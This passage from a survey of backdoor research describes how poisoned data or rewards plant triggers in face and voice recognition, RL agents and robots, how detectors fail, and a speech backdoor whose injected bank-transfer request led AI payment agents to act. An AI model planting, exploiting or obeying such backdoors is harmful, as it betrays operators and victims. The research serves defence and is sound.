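Wenger and colleagues also considered a weaker attacker, such as a paid contributor who supplies pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in a training set. The attacker poisoned a quarter of those pictures, and the target was one of the other 65 people. Sunglasses still worked every time, and the bandana and both tattoos worked at least 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 85% for dots and 68% for white tape. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on images with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and real ones then triggered the backdoor about as well as digital ones. An attacker can therefore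 make the poisoned images digitally, without photographing anybody.

Defences designed for digital triggers did badly. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, searching for the smallest change to inputs that makes a network always give the same answer. It flagged 60% of the networks with a dot trigger, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with a tattoo or bandana. STRIP, which blends each incoming picture with others and checks whether the answer stays unusually constant, caught between 11% and 41% of triggered pictures, depending on the object. Two methods that look for poisoned images in the training data found about half of them at best. Removing the images one of these methods found and retraining the network lowered attack success by less than 2%.

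One of these methods, activation clustering, assumes that triggered inputs activate different neurons from clean ones. This was true of the road-sign network in *BadNets*, where some neurons responded only to the sticker. In the face networks, the two sets of neurons overlapped considerably. Wenger and colleagues suggest that a network trained on ordinary faces already has features for objects such as glasses and scarves, so a backdoor can use those features without creating new ones.

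### Complete face recognition systems

The networks in both studies chose from a fixed list of people. A company that used one at its door would have to retrain it for every new employee, so practical systems compare embeddings instead, which lets them enrol people the network never saw in training. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for fixed lists perform poorly on these systems. They made backdoors work by changing the loss, but this requires the attacker to control the training procedure as well as the data.

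*On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2026) then showed that poisoned data can be enough if the attacker has an accomplice. The accomplice, who has a right to enter the building, enrols while wearing the trigger. Anybody who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice's stored embedding. The extractor therefore only has to give all triggered faces similar embeddings, without making them resemble a particular person's ordinary face. When the researchers poisoned and mislabelled 5% of the training images in their main experiments, close to 100% of pairs of triggered faces matched.

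They also tried the attack without the accomplice, training the extractor to match triggered faces with people who had enrolled normally. This never succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and it worked best in the networks that had learned their ordinary task worst. A 15% success rate would still be alarming at a real door, but it is far below the results for fixed lists.

Needing an accomplice also makes the backdoor harder to find by audit, because a triggered face matches only another triggered face. Le Roux and colleagues' test set of 2,048 photographs yields almost 2.09 million pairs of different people. At a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000, about 21 of those pairs would match by chance. A single photograph that happened to contain the trigger would add no false matches to those 21, and two would add only one.

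In a complete system, the trigger also has to get through the steps before the extractor. Suppose the first network finds 98% of triggered faces, the liveness check passes 20% of those, and the extractor matches 98% of the pairs that remain. The attack then succeeds 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.98 = 19% of the time, even though the extractor looks almost completely compromised on its own. Le Roux and colleagues describe a system where small patches gave a result close to this, with only about a fifth of triggered pictures passing the liveness check. A wave pattern spread over the whole face passed more often, and the attack succeeded up to 71.3% of the time.

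Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 combinations of networks and found that a backdoor in any of the three networks could compromise the whole system. The most damaging backdoor was in the network that finds faces. When the trigger appeared, this network put the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the software cropped the face at an angle. The liveness check and the extractor were clean, so a buyer who examined only the extractor would miss the backdoor. But neither had been trained on such distorted faces. The liveness check let them through and the extractor matched different people with one another, for an overall success rate of up to 93.4%.

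These percentages come from patterns that the researchers added to photographs digitally, and a wave across the whole face is much harder to wear than glasses. The early finding that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor holds for modern extractors, but the success rates of 90% or more for ordinary objects don't carry over directly to a complete system.

### Voices

Voice authentication works in much the same way, but uses an embedding of a person's speech instead of their face. Here too, the highest success rates come from systems with a fixed list of people. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others and barely changes their loudness. The filtered speech sounds much like the original. In six combinations of dataset and network, each with 251 speakers, the backdoored system identified filtered speech as the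 target's 97% of the time on average. Results varied when the researchers played the speech through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it, as an attacker might have to do at a real microphone.

In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicking sounds as triggers to attack up to 50 speakers at once, with success rates of up to 95%. They also attacked speaker verification, where the victim may not be in the training data, by targeting the training speaker whose voice most resembled the victim's. This worked up to 90% of the time when the two voices were very similar, and less often when they were less alike.

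In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues reversed the roles of attacker and victim by making the victim's voice the trigger in the speech-recognition models described earlier. An authentication system could correctly confirm who is speaking, and the backdoor would still activate. The harm comes afterwards, when the model alters what the person said.

In one test, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcripts of 93.2% of new recordings of the target and 1.7% of recordings of other people. The researchers passed the altered transcripts to four AI agents that could make payments in a simulated bank. Between 48% and 82% of those transcripts led to the transfer, depending on the agent.

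The attack is less reliable than its best results suggest. When the payload was a fixed phrase, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time for the main target, as noted earlier, but only between 50% and 68% of the time for four other people. Limiting the sound to the range of a telephone line reduced the main target's success rate to 53%, and results varied greatly between training runs. Some similar voices also triggered the backdoor. For one target, 10.9% of recordings of the people who sounded most like her did so.

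Further training on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, a widely used transcription model, even when the new data didn't include the target's voice. This training worked less reliably on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, where one clean dataset lowered the attack's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Voice-disguising software also reduced the attack's success, until the researchers included disguised recordings of the target in the poisoned data.

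### Getting past the rest of the building's security

The attack on the door works only if somebody has first tampered with the training data or the model. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that this is far from feasible for most outsiders, because they don't know which system a building uses. That is a good objection when the attacker is a burglar targeting one particular door, but a weaker one when it is an insider or a supplier whose network ends up in many buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers increasingly train on material collected from the internet, where anyone can upload a poisoned picture.

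Enrolment may be an easier point of entry. Le Roux and colleagues tested a specially designed face mask on extractors that had no backdoor. If an accomplice enrolled while wearing the mask, other people wearing it could match the accomplice about as often as with the patch backdoors. Staff could obstruct both attacks by supervising enrolment and asking people to remove masks, glasses and stickers. The same rule at the door would stop many of the triggers that Wenger and colleagues tested, but it would somewhat inconvenience people who need their glasses. It would be harder to enforce against makeup, which *From Detection to Correction* (2025) lists among the triggers in recent attacks.

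The liveness check that stopped most of the digital patches might not stop a stranger wearing an ordinary accessory such as glasses, because the stranger is a living person. An attacker can also put the backdoor in the liveness check itself. Le Roux and colleagues did this with four triggers in two networks, and at least 99.9% of triggered photographs and screen images passed as live faces. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a version in which the poisoned training pictures look unaltered to a person checking them.

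A second factor, such as a card or a PIN, is a stronger safeguard because the backdoor has no effect on it. The attacker would also have to steal the target's card or borrow the accomplice's. However, if the system uses the card only to look up whose face to expect, the face check is the only protection against a stolen card, and the backdoor defeats it. A memorized PIN would still keep the thief out.

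A guard who knows the staff by sight can also catch an impostor, if the guard checks the person's face and not just the green light. Entry logs are less useful on their own because they record the name of the employee the system matched, so the impostor's entry looks like that employee arriving at work. The log becomes evidence if the employee was on leave that day, or had already entered and not left. If the system also keeps the camera's pictures, the owner can run them through a recogniser from an unrelated supplier, which is unlikely to respond to the same trigger.

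## Game-playing agents and robots that fail on a signal

An agent that plays a game or steers a robot makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what it faces next. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as moving left. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that is higher when the action turned out well. The agent chooses actions by a rule called the policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is computed by a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward is the return. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return.

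An attacker can plant a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent by tampering with its rewards, since there are no labels to change. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *TrojDRL*, with what they believed were the first Trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents.

### Conditions on the return

Let f be the policy that honest training would have produced and g the backdoored one. E is the ordinary environment, and E′ is the same environment with the trigger added. R(g, E) is the average return of g in E. Kiourti and colleagues set three conditions:

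Without the trigger: R(g, E) is close to R(f, E).

With the trigger: R(g, E′) is as far below R(f, E) as possible.

For an honest agent: R(f, E′) is close to R(f, E).

The last condition ensures that the backdoor, not the mark itself, causes the failure. The yellow square in *BadNets* would not quite have met this condition, because it also caused some errors in a network without a backdoor.

These conditions apply to total reward, so they are looser than those for classifiers, which compare individual answers. A backdoored agent can pass an obstacle on the left where a clean agent passes on the right and still get the same total reward. A buyer who looks only at the total won't notice such differences, but some later defences check for them.

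### Why the target action looks best

Kiourti and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that the agent can expect from each state. The algorithm then works out how much better an action was than expected:

advantage = return after the action − the critic's estimate for the state

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in that state, and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

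The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the states and replaces the reward that follows. The new reward is +1 if the agent took the attacker's target action and −1 otherwise. Both values are within the normal range, so neither stands out.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the agent has four actions. Ignoring later rewards, the advantages in marked states are as follows:

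| Chance that the agent takes the target action | Average reward | Advantage of the target action | Advantage of any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

In both rows the target action is better than average, so training keeps making it more likely. This depends on the penalty for other actions. If every action in a marked state earned +1, the average would also be 1, so every advantage would be 0 and training would not favor the target action. Rewards in unmarked states are unaltered, so the agent still learns to play well there.

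Kiourti and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which replaces the agent's action with a random one in states containing the trigger and always rewards it. The trained agent then spreads its choices over many actions when the trigger appears.

They considered two attackers. The strong attacker trains the agent on a customer's behalf and can change the states, the rewards and the agent's actions. In targeted attacks, it forces the target action in half of the marked states and some other action in the rest, so that the algorithm trains on both. The weak attacker controls only the environment, for example by supplying the game in which the customer trains the agent. This attacker can't choose the agent's actions, and the customer can watch the training. But an agent in training tries many actions, so the attacker can wait for it to take the target action in a marked state and then reward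 it.

### Six Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents that played Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. For the targeted attacks, adding the patch to 20,000 of the 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough. Untargeted attacks and smaller patches required more altered states. With the patch on the screen, the agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time.

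The original study shows the loss of return only in graphs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, repeated the attack on four of the games and reported average returns over 1,000 rounds:

| Game | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 |

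The trigger cut the return by 84% to 93% in the first three games. In Pong, where the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's, the triggered agent still won narrowly on average. Results varied a lot between rounds. In Breakout, the triggered agent's return averaged 33.1 with a standard deviation of 81.7, so it must have scored well in some rounds despite the trigger.

Kiourti and colleagues measured how quickly an agent fails, which its average return doesn't show. Their measure, time to failure, is the number of consecutive frames that must carry the mark before the agent loses a life. They marked every frame of a Breakout game from a random point onward. For comparison, they measured how long each agent survived without the mark.

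| Breakout agent | Frames until a life is lost, with the mark | Frames until a life is lost, without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted, weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted | 20 | 741 |
| Honest | 723 | 613 |

The ball takes about 20 frames to return to the paddle, so a backdoored agent typically misses the next ball or one soon after. The weak attacker did almost as well as the strong one, which suggests that controlling the agent's actions adds little in this game. The agent without a backdoor lasted somewhat longer with the mark than without it, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviations of more than 360 frames.

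### Why defences for classifiers did not transfer

Kiourti and colleagues tried or considered three defences designed for classifiers. Two of them look for poisoned examples in the training data, so a customer who receives only a finished agent cannot use them.

The spectral signatures defense removes training examples that produce unusual activity in the network, then retrains the network. But retraining an agent means sending it back to an environment that may still contain the attack. The defender also can't retrain it as a classifier, because nobody has a list of correct actions for each state.

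Activation clustering is a defense that takes the inputs that lead to the same answer and sorts them into two groups by the activity they produce in the network, in the hope that one group holds the triggered inputs. When only one state in 4,000 carried the trigger, there were too few triggered states to form a group. Even when Kiourti and colleagues raised the share to 10%, the triggered states ended up in a group with clean ones. An agent may move left for several different reasons, so the clean states already formed two groups. Sorting into three groups did separate the triggered states, but a defender wouldn't know to choose three.

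The third defence, Neural Cleanse, needs only the finished network. It reconstructed a patch close to the real one for a targeted agent, but failed on the untargeted agent, whose trigger led to many different outputs instead of one. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that existing defences are not effective in reinforcement learning, but this is a little too strong given the targeted result. They also point out that all the known defences assumed a fixed list of possible outputs, whereas many robots choose a speed or an angle from a continuous range.

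### Better rewards, then no access to rewards

A reward of plus or minus one doesn't always teach the agent the attacker's target action. If that action gives +1 but ends the episode in a crash, while another gives −1 now and lets the agent earn 10 later, the agent earns more overall by ignoring the target action. A larger bonus would solve this case, but the agent may then learn to take a slower route to collect more bonuses, which would lower its performance without the trigger. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that in some tasks no fixed bonus gives the attacker both a reliable trigger and normal performance.

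Their attack adjusts each tampered reward to offset later gains and losses in the episode, so that these no longer affect the agent's choice in a marked state. They proved that, if the trigger never occurs naturally, an agent can earn the highest possible return during the tampered training only by always taking the target action in marked states and playing optimally everywhere else. A better training algorithm should therefore learn the backdoor more reliably.

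In six simulated tasks, including driving, trading bitcoin and two Atari games, the agents took the target action 100% of the time when the trigger appeared. They kept at least 96.5% of the return of an agent trained without the attack. A version of TrojDRL that doesn't control the agent's actions had success rates from 57.2% in a motorway-merging task to 99.8% in Breakout. The success rates measure how often the agent takes the chosen action, not how much harm results. The attack that reached 100% requires an attacker who has broken into the training computer and can edit finished episodes before the agent learns from them. In some tasks it can change rewards by very large amounts, which a victim who checks for unusual rewards might notice.

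Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, studied an attacker with much less access. Researchers often train robots in simulators that somebody else wrote. The simulator receives an action and returns the next state, but the user's own code may compute the reward. The simulator's supplier then can't see or change the reward, and all the earlier attacks needed to do at least one of these.

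The new attack, called Daze, punishes the agent for not taking the target action in states marked with the trigger. The simulator ignores the agent's choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. Random actions lead to poor results in almost any useful task, so the agent's reward falls without the attacker tampering with it.

In three simulated robot-control tasks, the Daze attack succeeded between 92.4% and 98.5% of the time, with little or no loss of normal return. SleeperNets succeeded at most 7.5% of the time and TrojDRL at most 65.5%. However, both were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and the researchers had to adapt them to continuous control. The trigger in these tasks was an extra number in the agent's input, which is about the easiest kind of trigger to learn. On four Atari games, with a patterned patch as the trigger, Daze succeeded at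 least 97.6% of the time.

Existing defences don't fit this attack well, because many compare the agent's behaviour with clean data, and a user who trains in a tampered simulator may have none. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can read, but acknowledge that a careful attacker could disguise the tampering as the random variation developers often add on purpose.

A simulator can also be a world model, a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a supplier of recordings could plant a backdoor through such a model by faintly altering the images, even though the recordings show only safe behaviour. The attacker needs full knowledge of the world model. The researchers completed the attack only in one simple task,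 in which an agent moves around a wall, and they say it remains unverified in realistic conditions.

### Physical robots

The Daze study also moved two backdoored policies from the simulator to real machines. A Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot, crossed an intersection safely until the trigger appeared, then accelerated into another robot. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These were demonstrations, and the reported success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for the two tasks come from simulation.

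In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), Huang, Ye and colleagues measured attack success on a real robot, a TurtleBot3 that used a camera and a laser distance scanner to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The patch changes the camera image but not the laser readings, which vary with the robot's position, so the policy never receives quite the same triggered input twice. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by training on a family of similar patches.

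| Results on the TurtleBot3 (%) | Reaches the goal, no trigger | Follows the attacker's command, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 91.1 | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6 | 34.5 |
| SleeperNets | 88.7 | 21.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1 | 83.5 |

SleeperNets had succeeded every time in its own simulated tasks, so success in simulation is a poor predictor of success on a robot. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' own method fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when they used a single fixed patch. The full method reached 76.3% with a different training algorithm.

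The paper describes an attacker who can only add patches to a small share of the training images, 5% in the main tests. But its procedure also adjusts the policy directly towards the attacker's command, which requires control of the training code. The result therefore shows that a dishonest trainer can make a printed trigger work on a real robot. It is weaker evidence that someone who can only tamper with images could do the same. The trials also cover just one type of robot, navigating indoors among fixed obstacles.

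Industrial robots often learn by copying human demonstrations, without rewards. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), changing five of about 50 demonstrations was enough to backdoor two commercial arms. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the camera's view, and they made the arm drop a part while lifting it. For each combination of arm and task, the arm dropped the part in at least eight of ten triggered runs and completed the task in at least eight of ten normal runs. Dropping a screw breaks no limit on speed, force or position, so a safety system that monitors only those limits would allow it.

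Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations barely helped, since the attack still worked in three or four of five runs. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a filter that finds suspicious objects in the background and paints over them before the image reaches the policy. With the filter, the arm completed the task in all five triggered runs, although they also counted one of these runs as a successful attack. The filter does not alter objects the robot is handling, so it would miss a trigger attached to one of them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists many more attacks on robot control, including some on models that combine vision, language and action.

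### Watching the agent while it runs

An older defence, published by Bharti and colleagues in 2022, cleans the input before the agent sees it. It learns which patterns of variation occur in clean game screens and removes everything else. It erased the white patch used as a trigger in Breakout, because clean screens never contain one. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated it by using a missing brick as the trigger. Missing bricks are normal in Breakout, so the filter left the gap in place, even though the game's rules made that particular gap practically impossible. The filter also took several days to run, longer than the agent took to train.

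Vyas and colleagues used activity inside the agent's network to detect triggered episodes. Their agent crossed a small grid world while avoiding squares of lava, a setting similar to one in TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds. The trigger, a cross of lava squares, made the agent walk into the lava. The defender records the usual activity range of each of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes, then flags an episode if too many neurons leave their range. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

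Despite the study's title, this method detects the trigger and leaves the backdoor in the policy, so a human driver or another backup has to take over after an alarm. Most alarms would be false if triggers were rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, there would be more than 30 false alarms for each genuine one. The 92% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers compared nine detectors at 80 alarm settings using triggered episodes, which a real defender wouldn't have. They tested the detector in one environment with one trigger.

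BehaviorGuard, a defence that Yu and colleagues developed, monitors the probabilities that an agent's policy gives to each action and scores how far they drift from their usual values in clean runs. Yu and colleagues found that backdoored agents tend to drift even when no trigger is present. This is possible because a backdoored agent can match a clean agent's return without choosing the same actions.

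If the score stays above its limit for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with the most common ones at the same point in clean runs. The limit is set so that 5% of clean steps exceed it. Five in a row would happen by chance about three times in ten million if steps were independent, but neighbouring frames in a game are similar, so false interventions are likely to be more common. In Breakout, waiting five frames would still leave roughly 15 to 20 frames before the agent typically loses a life.

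With the trigger present, BehaviorGuard raised the average return to 517.8 in Breakout, 783.2 in Space Invaders, 1,656.1 in Seaquest and 18.2 in Pong, all close to or above the returns without the trigger. SHINE, an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the policy, scored higher in Breakout and Space Invaders but took 6.75 hours, including the test games, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. When the attacker had limited the size of the reward changes, SHINE recovered only 72% of the lost performance, while BehaviorGuard recovered all of it.

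BehaviorGuard needs trustworthy clean runs, and the defender may have to collect new ones whenever the policy or its environment changes. Its replacement actions depend on the time step, not the state of the game, so they may work less well where episodes vary more. Yu and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who trains the agent to keep its drift low.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) assumes that the defender can't see the action probabilities either, only the states and the chosen actions. It builds a statistical model of normal behaviour from 20,000 clean episodes. The model's uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, and PolicyGuard treats high uncertainty as a sign of a backdoor. It checks each step as it happens.

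Guo and Huang measured how often a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on three Atari games with pixel triggers and 0.859 on four two-player games in which an opponent's moves were the trigger. STRIP, the blending test that did poorly on faces, scored 0.900 on the pixel triggers, but it needs the action probabilities. On an attack that stores the bad behaviour in a separate policy and switches to it with an ordinary "if" statement, STRIP scored 0.482 and PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

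Against a newer attack from 2025, the detector caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, while flagging about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms, so an operator couldn't stop the agent at each one. Detection became much worse when the researchers added strong random noise to the states.

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about the defence. In two of the two-player games, they chose bad actions that the statistical model would treat as normal and tried to train an agent to take them when triggered. The agent didn't learn the backdoor until more than 40% of its training was poisoned. By then it played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the model no longer treated its triggered actions as normal.

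## Why backdoors can do more harm in a sequence of decisions

The backdoored Breakout agent in the previous section lost a life within a few dozen frames, but the mark had to stay on the screen the whole time. Hendrycks and colleagues considered backdoors particularly important in systems that make sequences of decisions, because a trigger could lead an agent to pursue "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". Such an agent would be more dangerous because it would keep working towards the attacker's goal after the trigger had disappeared, using the skills it had learned for its proper task.

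### A patch that appears for one step

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, built a small agent of this kind at GE Research. It starts at the bottom of a grid scattered with holes. The user wants it to reach a square at the top right, and the attacker wants it to reach one at the top left. The agent sees only its own square and the eight around it, and the holes change position each episode, so it needs to remember some of what it has seen and done.

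The memory comes from a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design from 1997 for handling sequences. Each unit in an LSTM stores a number called the cell state and updates it at every step:

new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new information

The network computes each gate, a number between 0 and 1, from its current observation and its own previous output. If the forget gate is 0.9 and nothing new comes in, only 0.5% of the stored value remains after 50 steps. If it is 0.999, 86% remains after 150 steps, so a unit can keep a single fact for a whole episode.

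Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary training episodes with tampered ones, in which a coloured patch appeared in the agent's view for one step at a random moment. The agent earned 1 for reaching the correct destination and −1 for falling into a hole or reaching the wrong destination. The correct destination was the user's until the patch appeared and the attacker's after that. To do well in both kinds of episode, the agent had to remember whether it had seen the patch.

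The researchers compared one backdoored agent with a clean agent of the same design, running each 1,000 times on every grid. Both had trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. There, without the patch, one agent reached the user's destination 94.8% of the time and the other 93.4%. (The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, evidently by mistake.) The results on other grids were as follows:

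| Correct destination reached (%) | Clean agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, patch shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11 × 11, 11 holes | 98.1 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| 23 × 23, 23 holes | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

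On most grids, after seeing the patch once, the agent went to the attacker's destination almost every time. The attack worked poorly on the smallest grid, possibly because the agent's memory had too little time to settle. Without the patch, the backdoored agent did nearly as well as the clean agent on grids close to the training size but worse on larger ones, so a buyer who tested it on a 27-by-27 grid could have noticed a problem.

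On the empty 23-by-23 grid, the agent went to the attacker's destination without seeing the patch. All 1,000 runs on an empty grid are identical, so the 0% reflects a single accidental result.

### Where the network keeps the switch

To find out how the agent stored information about the patch, Yang and colleagues recorded the values inside both networks over 350 runs with the patch and 350 without it. Some units did not respond to the patch, while others changed sharply but soon returned to normal. Only the backdoored agent had units that left their usual range when the patch appeared and stayed outside it for a long time.

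The researchers then changed the values of some of these units while the agent was moving. The agent still avoided holes but headed for the other destination, and the change worked in both directions. This is better evidence than the recordings alone because it shows that the units control where the agent goes, although the study gives no success rate for the intervention.

The experiment also shows how a backdoored agent can act coherently. The agent uses the same navigation skills for both goals, so the backdoor only has to change the goal. Someone watching for clumsy moves would see none. The experiment doesn't test whether the result is destructive, since moving a dot to the wrong corner of a grid is harmless.

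The same units probably explain the accident on the empty grid. A long run of ordinary observations pushed them out of range around step 24, and the agent changed course. Yang and colleagues suggest monitoring such units and resetting them when they drift, but they expect that a clean agent would sometimes need lasting signals too, for example to make a long U-turn. They also describe how an attacker might delay the change in behaviour after the trigger, or add a second trigger that returns the agent to normal. Either would make it harder to work out afterwards what set off the backdoor.

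### An opponent that stands still

An attacker who can't place a patch in an agent's view may still be able to influence what the agent sees. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger in four games between simulated robots. In Run to Goal, tested with four-legged and humanoid robots, two robots face each other and the first to reach its finish line wins. In You Shall Not Pass, one robot tries to block another from reaching the line. In Sumo, a robot wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls.

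The trigger was the opponent standing still briefly. Wang and colleagues chose this because it looks less suspicious than a strange movement but differs enough from normal play for the network to recognise it.

The researchers first trained a robot to lose quickly, by reversing its reward and adding a penalty for every step that passed. Next they wrote a program that played to win until the opponent froze and then played to lose. Finally, they trained an LSTM to imitate recordings of this program. The recordings had no label for the trigger, so the network had to infer from the opponent's movements whether it had occurred, and then remember it. Losing quickly was important because, they said, an LSTM's memory fades over hundreds of steps. Their losing robot needed 12% to 51% fewer steps to lose than one that did nothing.

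| Results over 1,000 games (%) | Wins, two clean robots | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 51.0 | 49.9 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.4 | 47.1 | 9.9 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 | 49.9 | 17.0 | 50.1 | 83.0 |
| Sumo | 35.5 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored robot's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also state that the robot lost 4% to 33% more often, but this is true of only three of the games. In Run to Goal with humanoids, its loss rate fell by 31 points because 69% of matches ended in a tie. The attacker could stop the victim from winning but usually didn't win either. In Sumo, the backdoored robot's win rate was 7 points lower than a clean robot's even without the trigger, which a careful buyer might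 notice.

The study compares these results with games between two normal robots. Testing a clean robot against an opponent that froze would have helped show whether the odd behaviour alone caused some of the failures.

The switch was also less reliable than the one in the grid world. When the four-legged opponent froze for five steps, the victim won 40.9% of its games. Reducing this to 5% took a freeze of 100 steps, which is conspicuous in a race.

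Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on 1,000 normal matches. The triggered robot's win rate rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three of the four games and fell by 5 in the fourth. Further training changed the win rate by no more than about one point, probably because normal opponents seldom freeze.

### Memory that outlasts the trigger

Suppose an episode has 200 steps and the trigger appears once, at step 50. An agent without memory makes one wrong decision, or 0.5% of its total. An agent that switches goals at step 50 spends the remaining 150 steps, or 75% of the episode, pursuing the attacker's goal. To get as many wrong decisions from the agent without memory, the attacker would have to show the trigger about 150 times, and someone could notice it each time.

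The agent may return to normal before the end. If it has a 2% chance of doing so at each step, the expected number of wrong steps falls from 150 to about 48.

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report measurements close to this comparison. They attacked agents that use a world model to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. The attack changes only the world model, which then gives false predictions favouring the attacker's action to the part of the agent that chooses actions. The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the simulated scene halfway through an episode and stays for 16% of the episode's length.

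Two of the agents, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, carry an internal state from one step to the next. TD-MPC2 plans afresh each time from a short stretch of recent observations. In a task called Finger Spin, the trigger had the following effects:

| Agent and trigger | Return lost (%) |
|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, sphere visible for 16% of the episode | 17.9 |
| TD-MPC2, sphere visible throughout | 99.8 |
| DreamerV3, sphere visible for 16% of the episode | 50.2 |
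| DreamerV3, as above, but not trained to continue after the sphere disappears | 21.3 |

An agent that earns its return evenly over the episode should lose about 16% of it if it errs only while it sees the sphere, and 50% if it never recovers, because it then loses everything from the halfway point. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 came close to these two figures.

In the last row, DreamerV3 mostly recovered unless Huang and colleagues trained it to keep choosing the attacker's action after the sphere had gone, so memory alone wasn't enough. They trained this over eight steps for DreamerV3 but only two for TD-MPC2, so the difference between the agents may not come entirely from their memories. Each result is an average of ten episodes, which is a small sample.

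All three agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal return when no trigger appeared. Pruning 15% of DreamerV3's features reduced the loss from 50% to 28%, mainly by shortening the effect. The agent still responded to the trigger while the sphere was visible. Adapted versions of SHINE and Neural Cleanse barely helped. Huang and colleagues tested the attack only in simulators, and the planted behaviour was one fixed action repeated, which is persistent but much simpler than a plan.

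### When one wrong action is enough

An agent without memory can also do lasting damage if one wrong action leaves it in a situation it can't handle. Robots that learn from demonstrations have this problem even when nobody has tampered with them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a small error can take a robot into states that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make more errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the resulting error can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the run. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by forcing the first error.

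In the 200-step example, let q be the probability that the wrong action at step 50 throws the agent off for the rest of the episode. The expected number of wrong steps is then

1 + 150q

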